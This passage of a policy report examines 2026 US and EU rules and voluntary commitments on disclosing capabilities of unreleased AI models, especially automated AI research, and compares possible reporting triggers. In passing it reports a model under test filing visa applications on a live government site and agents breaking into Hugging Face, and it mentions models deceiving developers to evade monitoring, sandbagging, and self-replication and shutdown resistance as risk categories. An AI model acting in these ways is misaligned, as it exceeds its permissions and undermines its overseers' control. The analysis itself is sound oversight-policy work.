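Most voluntary commitments take effect at release. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House to publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models when they released them publicly. They also agreed, without a deadline, to work towards sharing information about dangerous or emerging capabilities with governments and one another. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could keep all these promises without telling the public about a model it used only internally.

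The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, goes further inside the company. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing. The text fits on one page and sets out four layers of control:

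1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

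The words "during training" matter most for an unreleased model, because they mean that a company should be monitoring what the model can do long before release and that an outsider should be checking that the company does so. But the reports go no further than the company's board. The accord sets no threshold that creates a duty to disclose, no deadline, and no requirement to notify the public or government. It does not name AI research among the areas it covers, although its list of examples leaves room for it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. Companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves.

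The accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that discussing perplexity could serve the accord's promise of shared standards, so the accord may still lead to a disclosure norm. But Microsoft published its figure without having signed the accord, while Anthropic signed but had not published one by late November.

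Trump's June executive order on government access before release is also voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked for 90 days instead of a month.

### The case that voluntary disclosure is enough

The Trump administration has come closest to arguing that companies can manage disclosure themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Trump's view that firms should police their own technology. Developers' record gives that view some support. Since 2024 their announcements have become more frequent and more informative, and the best contain more than the bare notice in the Kokotajlo and Ball proposal. A legislature writing a rule in 2024 probably would not have thought to require perplexity figures, and might have chosen a test that soon became too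 easy for new models.

A mandate might also make companies say less. A firm with a legal duty to report tends to ask its lawyers for the safest wording and may stop volunteering anything more. Anthropic is a partial example. After its stock market listing, it entered a quiet period until December 14, which restricts what a newly listed company may say. thezvi suggested that this could make it legally risky for Anthropic to match OpenAI's figures. If he is right, the law was already discouraging a disclosure that many people in the field wanted. This is a good reason to draft a rule carefully, perhaps protecting companies that say more than it requires. It is a weaker argument against having a rule at all, because a clear legal duty would also settle whether Anthropic was allowed to speak.

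The main problem with the voluntary case is that only the developers know how many models crossed a major threshold without an announcement. Ten announcements show that companies sometimes disclose early, but without that number, nobody else can conclude that they do so reliably. Outside evaluators could supply it. The accord does not call for its auditors to publish a yearly statement of whether each company disclosed every model above an agreed level, but such a statement would make the voluntary approach much more convincing.

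Voluntary disclosure also depends on which companies are willing at the time. When Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI, he remarked that it had shared more than Anthropic did. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argued that OpenAI's decision showed the numbers could not be very sensitive commercially. He urged Anthropic to publish its own but could not compel it to. A company also need not follow its own public position. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that its chief executive's call to slow the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

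OpenAI no longer defends the voluntary approach. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that industry standards should complement mandatory rules. The federal rules he listed include independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. He did not list a duty to announce capability milestones before release, though the shared measures could become one. The administration has moved a little in the same direction. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force that Trump set up after the accord, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

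Developers could announce even less by choice if they stop releasing their best models. Mills reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or to let outsiders use them only through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Almost every voluntary commitment to the public is tied to a release, as is much of the commercial reason to disclose capabilities. Companies would probably still announce discoveries for prestige, as the Riemann proof suggests. They would have much less reason to announce that a model had become good at AI research, since that ability would be worth most to them while rivals did not know about it.

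## What does the law already require for unreleased models?

Most laws on frontier AI, like most voluntary promises, take effect when a company releases a model. Suppose a developer found that a model it uses only internally could automate the company's research. As of December 2026, no US law in force would clearly require it to tell the public, and no federal law would require it to tell the government. California might receive a summary up to three months later, if the company itself linked the ability to a possible catastrophe. The European Union might be entitled to more information, but it is unsettled whether EU law covers a model used only inside the company.

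| Law | What a developer must send before any release | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
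| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed a computing threshold, if the Act applies | European Commission | Two weeks | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The 2023 executive order

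For a little over a year, the federal government required some AI companies to report on their models before release. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numerical values that make it work), how the company protected them, and what its safety tests had found.

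The reporting duty depended on the size of the training run, so it covered a model long before release, even if the company never released it. But officials would not necessarily have learned that a model could automate research. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the order listed the abilities on which companies had to report results. The list included help with biological weapons, exploiting software flaws and self-replication, but not AI research.

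The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make this a quarterly report. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Another Biden document, a National Security Memorandum, came closer to covering the ability that worries Kokotajlo. It told Commerce to test, among other things, whether models could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities" (quoted in Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Testing was voluntary for companies, so a developer could decline to submit a model.

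### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and directly covers internal use. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state the regular summaries listed in the table.

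A summary might not mention automated research, because SB 53 does not count skill at AI research as a catastrophic risk in itself. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A company would have to include automated research in its assessment only if it thought such research made loss of control more likely.

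The incident-reporting rule is even less likely to apply. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or loss of control over it is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if no one is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that does excellent research and behaves well would never trigger an incident report.

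The three-month schedule is also slow compared with the gap between internal use and release. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. A company could meet SB 53's schedule and still leave the state uninformed for three months. If Willison's six-week guess about GPT-6 Astra is right, OpenAI could have both started using that model internally and released it between two summaries.

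A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have to provide these summaries. The publicity from a penalty may matter more than the money.

SB 53's supporters see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a first step and says California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. That is a fair defence of the law, but the evidence it produces on such automation will depend heavily on what each company chooses to assess.

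New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, differs mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies would have to report an accident or a dangerous deception to the new office within three days, but would not separately have to report that a model had become an excellent researcher. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework. An auditor might notice an unreported finding, but only if the framework required the company to act on it.

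State laws of this kind also leave out companies with little revenue. A start-up could spend billions of dollars training a model and use it only to build a better one. If it sold nothing, it would fall below California's revenue threshold and would not have to give the state summaries of internal risk, although the basic incident duty would still apply.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has a lower computing threshold than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan and buy computing power in advance, so the Act's drafters expected them to know before training ended that a model would meet the threshold. Providers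 must also test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

From this notice, officials would learn that a large model existed or was on its way, but not what it could do. More detail comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Pistillo points out that the code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

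Signatories define tiers of risk. In the safety frameworks they send to the AI Office, they must say when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. This estimate is the closest thing in existing law or official codes to advance notice of a capability milestone, though it can be vague or wrong. A full report on a particular model is due only around the time the company puts it on the market. Incident reports are due two to fifteen days after the company learns of the incident, depending on the harm.

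### Does the EU Act reach internal deployment?

Pistillo calls this an open question, and the Act's wording supports both sides.

The Act arguably covers internal use. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service in the Union, and its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's own use. The Act can also apply to a company outside Europe if people in the Union use the system's output. An American developer might therefore be covered if its engineers in Dublin or Paris worked with an unreleased model.

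Those provisions are about AI systems, but the duties that matter most here fall on providers of general-purpose models. For models, the Act's scope clause refers only to placing them on the market. An explanatory recital extends this to a company's own model when it is part of a system that the company sells or puts into service. It excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

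Two exceptions strengthen the case against applying the EU AI Act to unreleased models. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo, who focuses on the scientific research exception, argues that these articles can be consistent with the rules on scope instead of cancelling them.

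The research exception causes the most trouble for a disclosure rule, because a company could most easily describe a model as existing only for research if it keeps the model in-house to build a successor. A regulator could reply that improving a commercial product is not purely scientific, or that a model that also writes the company's product code has more than one purpose. Both replies seem reasonable, but a company would have little reason to accept either without a ruling.

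The dispute matters more if the model is never released. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release. For a model like that, the question is mainly how early the duties begin. If a company never releases its best model, the Act might not apply to that model at all.

### The gap in US federal law

A Reuters explainer, carried by CNA on September 16, 2026, concluded that US law has no broad requirement for AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour or "alarming new capabilities" that have not yet caused concrete harm. A company that found something alarming in testing might have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the discovery also involved a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

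Some general laws could still apply. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and public companies must report material cybersecurity incidents to investors. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresented the safety of its AI, including by concealing known dangers. The commission might punish a misleading public statement afterwards, but this power does not set a deadline for developers to report a new ability. Early government access under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary.

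### The bills in Congress

The pending bill closest to a capability disclosure rule is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on June 25, 2026. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department. Reportable matters would include evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems". For the most serious reports, including evidence that a model can improve itself, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

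So Moran's bill treats an ability as an incident. The developer in the example would have to report it even if nothing had gone wrong, and Congress would know within days, though the public might not. The duty would cover only models that Commerce had designated as meeting its capability thresholds, so it could miss a model that officials had never heard of. The bill would work much better if Commerce set general criteria that companies had to apply themselves than if it listed models by name.

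The Great American AI Act is broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft in early June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists requirements for developers to disclose information about frontier models and obtain a form of outside audit. Transformer considered it the best AI safety bill so far, but the draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release.

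In July its frontier safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large frontier developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could request them. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. If the penalty accrued daily, a report three months late could cost a developer about $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

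The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, so finding that a model could automate research would not be reportable by itself. Its incident rule is broader than California's because stealing a model's weights or losing control of it would count even if no one was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, noted that the bill cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The revenue threshold for large developers would fall to $50 million over three years, and they would also need to spend at least $1 billion on AI. A company with no revenue would still not meet the revenue threshold.

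Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (automated AI research that needs few people) and submit to audits of it. This would close the gap in the current definition. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

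The July bill would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers, which would probably prevent a state from adding its own capability notice. An outline that Trahan released on November 19 would instead let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Industry groups want one national standard, and a federal minimum would leave the rules less uniform. Most of the existing law has come from states, and the outline would let supporters of disclosure keep pursuing it there.

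Two proposals in the Senate are weaker on this point. Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act on September 24. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* describes disclosures about the data that models collect and the safeguards on them, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Companies would update these disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an existing one, so an internal discovery alone would not require disclosure.

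Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that is not yet a bill. It would require developers to report material safety and security incidents promptly, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because of the word "unsafe", a developer could decide that its automated research is safe and doesn't need to be reported.

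None of these measures was law in early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and Moran will co-chair a new cross-party AI safety caucus, which may help, but a bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The Super Intelligence Force

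The Trump administration has moved faster than Congress on AI incidents, though without a new statute. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how developers should report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including incidents during training.

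Nothing in the law that Reuters reviewed a month earlier would enforce the instruction to disclose immediately, although the instruction sounds like a legal duty. MeriTalk reported that Clayton wants government to stay informed about technological developments as well as harms, without holding companies back. Those developments could include new capabilities, but the reporting process so far is about things going wrong.

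### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that the government, through CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

Under the same plan, companies would report critical safety incidents only when they involved deployed models, which would probably leave out an accident during internal use. On automated research, OpenAI's plan went further than most of the bills. Developers would share measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement with CAISI, and certified outside assessors would check the measurements periodically and also look at highly capable internal deployments. The developer in the example would therefore have to give CAISI some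 information, but OpenAI gave no deadline and named no level of ability that would require an immediate report.

The plan is weakest on measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy think tank, objected that the plan's most important requirements depend on things that do not yet exist, including metrics for recursive self-improvement and certified assessors. OpenAI acknowledged that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress and wanted CAISI to develop them urgently. Until CAISI does so, a law based on the plan would let developers decide what to measure, as SB 53 does now.

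In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a lighter framework that Congress or a state could adopt quickly. A large developer would publish a plan for managing risks from weapons and from misaligned models acting on their own, and certify that it was following the plan. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. The plan would be public before any particular model was finished, but the system card would still not be due until deployment. A developer that found its internal model could automate research would not have to report this unless its own plan required it.

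## What should trigger a report?

Kokotajlo and Ball would require a report when a developer first observes a major capability under its own safety plan. A legislature could instead write its own list of reportable capabilities, or require a report when a company's research changes by a measured amount or when a new catastrophic risk appears. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their own research to test all four triggers on the same facts. Some would have required a report early in the year, and others would still not have required one by September.

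### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement, its name for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how the same researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by several months in which its models make improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

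OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator. At the pace the test specifies, each large improvement takes about four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have made about three such improvements, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before it could declare the threshold crossed. The arrival of a superhuman scientist should give earlier warning. But the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not explained how such an agent would differ from current models, which already beat people at some narrow tasks. Without a criterion, the company can wait for the slower speed test.

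The same essay notes that Anthropic has used a factor of two where OpenAI uses five. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

The two companies also measure speed against different baselines. OpenAI compares its pace with its pace in 2024, so hiring more people or buying more chips would count towards its fivefold figure. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would be without help from AI. This isolates the effect of AI, but nobody can observe that baseline.

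Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes the danger partly in terms of who ends up with the technology. As quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025), it refers to "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress" and to other powerful models spreading unsafely as a result. From that description alone, it is unclear whether a company that greatly sped up its own research, without any misuse, would have anything to report.

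Using these frameworks as legal triggers would save lawmakers from drafting thresholds, and developers already test against their own. But a threefold speedup in research would cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. A law would also have to specify which document it meant, because OpenAI publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. That framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but names none for automated research.

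### A list of abilities in law

A statutory list would hold every company to the same standard, and no company could change it. Moran's bill comes closest so far, with its item on models that can "autonomously accelerate" AI development. The list should also name the evaluation that would detect each ability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Biden's 2023 order never required companies to run particular evaluations or to report particular abilities when they emerged. Her paper is about a hypothetical AGI project run by the US government, but her recommendation carries over to private companies.

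For automated research, a workshop in July 2025 produced something close to a draft list. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held it, and Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) wrote up the results in *When AI Builds AI*. They arrange AI research into a ladder of increasingly difficult work:

1. Software and hardware engineering, including debugging and chip design.
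2. Conducting experiments, from gathering data to analysing the results.
3. Ideation, which means proposing experiments and working out what they show.
4. Strategy and leadership, such as setting a research direction.

A legislature could require a report each time a model reached a new rung. Tests exist for engineering, and a few for experiments, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for ideation or strategy. They also warn that there may be little data on the upper rungs until shortly before full automation. A list limited to testable abilities would therefore trigger reports on the early rungs and might miss the one that Kokotajlo worries about most. As a partial remedy, the workshop suggested tracking how quickly models move from one rung to the next.

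Definitions take time as well. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its commentary on OpenAI's June plan, cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled what counted as a reportable incident. Congress could have CAISI maintain a list of AI abilities, but the institute points out that US law generally makes an agency consult the public and justify each change to binding requirements. The list could easily fall a model generation behind.

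### Measures of the research itself

A company can also measure how AI is changing its own work instead of testing what a model can do in principle. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level zero, AI plays no part in a task. At level three, it does large portions under close human direction. At level four, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level five, it works without human involvement. Anthropic rated its internal work by examining Slack messages and other records. Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work had reached level three or higher, and none had reached level five.

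OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

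More AI work does not mean proportionally faster research, because the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*):

- When AI does 26 percent of the work, research runs about 1.35 times as fast.
- To double the speed, AI must do half the work.
- To reach OpenAI's factor of five, it must do four-fifths.

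The formula is too simple to use as a forecast, since AI needs time to do its share and also speeds up work it only helps with. But it explains how Anthropic could truthfully report both that Claude leads a quarter of its research and that the research has not doubled in speed. A trigger based on AI's share of the work will normally fire well before one based on speed.

Under the definition Clymer and colleagues suggest, AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering once losing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 allows a rough check. If the remaining staff could keep every agent running after the layoffs, the company would meet the definition once an agent's workday was worth about a sixth of a person's. If losing half the staff also meant losing half the agents, the figure would be about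 a third. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what an agent's workday is worth, and running time is a poor guide to results. But both thresholds are low enough that a regulator would have had good reason to ask whether OpenAI met the definition.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a trigger that also belongs in this group: a "material change" in a company's use of AI. OpenAI has endorsed a version with no threshold, in which the law would require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

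### A new catastrophic risk

Clymer and colleagues, drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, recommend that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of abilities developed through AI-accelerated research. This includes anything they learn from AI agents they use only internally.

The recommendation is one of four safeguards proposed to be in place by the time AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic abilities, meaning those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The proposal defines this point as agents reaching such abilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of ordinarily skilled people and less than 100 times the computing power used to train a leading model. It includes no metric for this point and describes its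 thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Under this proposal, the duty to report therefore begins when the risk appears.

Requiring a report only when AI-accelerated research has caused a catastrophically dangerous ability would produce few reports, each about something a government plainly needs to know. This fits the worry that governments need time to prepare after learning of a dangerous ability and before it spreads to malicious people. But the reports would often come late. A company could automate most of its research without reporting anything, so long as no model had yet become catastrophically dangerous. Its staff would also have to decide whether AI-accelerated research had caused the new ability, which would be hard to tell when they use AI for nearly everything.

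### The 2026 record under each trigger

The table applies the triggers to what OpenAI and Anthropic made public. None of these rules was in force, and the percentage lines are examples.

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's main speed threshold (fivefold or twofold) | Not reached | Not reached by August | The company's |
| OpenAI's High level for self-improvement | Arguable by September 6 | Does not apply | OpenAI's |
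| Statutory list: "autonomously accelerate" AI development | Arguable, probably not reached | Arguable, probably not reached | The company's, then a regulator's |
| The same item without "autonomously" | February | August at the latest | The company's, then a regulator's |
| AI leads 10 percent of research | No figure published | Between April and June | Anthropic's, using its own models as raters |
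| AI leads 25 percent of research | No figure published | August | Anthropic's, using its own models as raters |
| New catastrophic risk | August, or July on a stricter view | April, if Mythos's hacking ability counts | The company's |

OpenAI did not say in its September post whether the research intern met the High level. The median researcher was using agents daily, at a cost of more than 600 dollars at public prices, and some of the tasks would have taken a skilled person days, which suggests that it did. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months, and a good mid-career engineer would need less help. Reasonable people could disagree, but under a rule based on the developer's own framework, only OpenAI's opinion would have counted.

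The word "autonomously" in the statutory list delays the reporting date by at least six months. OpenAI announced in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug its own training, which is arguably a model accelerating AI development. But engineers directed it, and in August people were still supervising the work that Claude led. With that word in the text, lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the companies had nothing to report.

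We can only estimate when the share passed 10 percent, because Anthropic's figures cover only February and August. If the share grew by the same number of percentage points each month, it passed 10 percent in April. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it did so in June or slightly later. These dates are about three to five months before Anthropic published the index on September 17.

The catastrophic-risk trigger depends on when someone decides that the risk is real. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford, then head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (July 25, 2026) that if the break-in did not count as Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. The article also included the view that the threshold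 might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

OpenAI did not warn about Astra until August 7 and did not confirm the Critical rating until September 1, 38 days after an outside expert assessed the public evidence. It took this long even though OpenAI had written down the threshold in advance and cybersecurity has better tests than automated research does.

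### Who does the rating

OpenAI and Anthropic graded themselves in every row of the table. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, left out uncertain cases, and called its measurements preliminary.

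Whether a trigger fires can depend more on which measure it uses than on how carefully that measure is taken. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic published an eightfold figure for code, which it called an overstatement, and that the median answer in a staff survey was a fourfold gain. In August the company estimated that its research had actually sped up by less than a factor of two. A trigger set at "three times as productive" would have fired on the first two figures but not on the third, which is closest to the pace of research.

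Staff surveys are especially doubtful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Surveys are still worth having, since researchers see the change before anyone else. Toner and colleagues rate researchers' impressions among the most valuable indicators and the easiest to collect, but warn that they sometimes mislead.

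A disclosure law would also change the direction of errors in companies' self-ratings. Toner and colleagues point out that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, which currently favours high numbers. If a high number created a legal duty, a company might prefer a low one. The 2026 figures are therefore a poor guide to how the same companies would rate themselves under a mandate.

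Outsiders could do the rating, but they have done very little in this area. According to the critical essay on OpenAI's red line, the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance on tests, but none for self-improvement. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) that Anthropic planned to bring in third-party evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. Those evaluators could check a sample of the index's ratings, which would improve its credibility more than any refinement of the scale.

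The Institute for Security and Technology is more worried about who writes the test, since OpenAI's plan would have CAISI work out its measures with the developers. The institute argues that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. It wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say. It adds that government staff could do the assessments themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers.

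### Tests that reach their ceiling

A test from outside the company would avoid some of these problems. The best known is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Toner and colleagues considered it unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because its trend had been fairly steady. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

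The test can still serve as a trigger for thresholds below its ceiling. It could have clearly shown whether Mythos Preview met an eight-hour threshold, but not a 40-hour one. It also couldn't support a rule meant to detect OpenAI's research intern, since a few days of a researcher's work exceeds 16 hours. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, reached its ceiling even faster. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. A statute that named a particular score would probably go out of date before anyone could amend it.

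These tests also do not measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, which supporters of disclosure most want to know. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this and that only evidence from inside the companies can. The company has an interest in being the source of that evidence, but it is right that benchmarks cannot show this, because two developers with equally capable models could rely on those models to very different degrees.

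### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

A trigger tied to a developer's own framework changes whenever the developer revises the framework. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. OpenAI also split up an older category, Model Autonomy. Self-improvement kept its own High and Critical levels, but autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, became a "research category" with no such levels.

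OpenAI's reason was that its understanding of the replication threat was not yet mature, which may well be true. But a disclosure rule based on OpenAI's actual 2025 framework might not have required a notice of the discovery in *AI 2027* that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself.

OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it can build or adopt tests that follow it closely. That is sensible for a company deciding where to put safeguards. A reporting rule with the same condition would never require reports on the abilities people understand least.

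A law could require the company to keep reporting against its old thresholds until a regulator had reviewed the new ones. Requiring the company to give notice of the revision would be simpler and take almost no work. Neither would help if a threshold was too high from the start, which is the argument for adding at least one threshold that companies do not set.

### The incentive not to test

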